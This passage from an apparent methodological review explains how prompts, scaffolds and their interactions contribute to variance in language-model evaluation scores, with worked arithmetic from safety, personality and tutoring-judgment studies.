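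| *CoMPASS* | Models' replies in planned conversations | Simulated users, runs | Residual, 78.9% of the variance not explained by model and conversation | Not varied |

### Why prompt effects look large in some studies and negligible in others

A prompt that shifts every answer slightly will look unimportant in an analysis of single answers, but it can be a large source of error in an average. Suppose the prompt contributes a variance of 0.002, and independent differences between items and chance variation together contribute 0.198. The prompt then accounts for 1% of the variance of a single answer. Averaging over 100 items with the same prompt reduces the other variance to 0.00198 but leaves the prompt variance at 0.002, so the prompt accounts for about half of the variance of the average.

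The scaffold results are a real example of this. The scaffold that split up questions lowered safety by 7.3 percentage points, which is more than the whole range of overall scores among the four lowest-scoring models. The other two scaffolds lowered it by 0.8 points each. The variance of the four set-ups' averages is therefore about 0.0009. A single safe-or-unsafe answer has a variance of about 0.19 when 74% of answers are safe. Dividing the first variance by the second gives the scaffold's 0.5%.

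Changes to single answers can cancel out in the trait score, as they did in one model's extraversion score on the TRAIT test. A study that counts changed answers will then report a large effect where one that compares trait scores will report almost none.

A factor can have a small main effect but large interactions. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, the prompt alone accounted for 2% of the variance. Including its interactions, except the four-way one, raises the total to about 24%, most of it from the interaction between model, prompt and transcript. No prompt was consistently better or worse, but the choice of prompt changed which lessons a model misjudged. In the safety test, Messing likewise found that prompt wording had little effect on its own, but that its effect differed between judges.

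The estimated size of prompt effects also depends on how much the prompts differ. For the safety test, Messing had a language model rephrase the judge's instructions and regards the prompt component as a lower bound, since prompts written by people would probably vary more. Schwager and colleagues adapted instructions from several research groups and found larger effects. Haase and colleagues included prompts designed to change the result.

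In the early personality results from Gupta and colleagues, the prompt accounts for about 95% of the variance in ChatGPT's average trait scores under three prompts. The trait × prompt interaction accounts for about 5%, and the trait component is zero. These figures come from applying the mean-square formulas with the five traits as the objects of measurement.

That calculation would give a different result for other objects of measurement. ChatGPT's five trait scores were close together under each prompt, so the true variance was small relative to the prompt effect. The personas in *Stable Personas* had widely spaced scores, so a six-point shift between wordings looked negligible.
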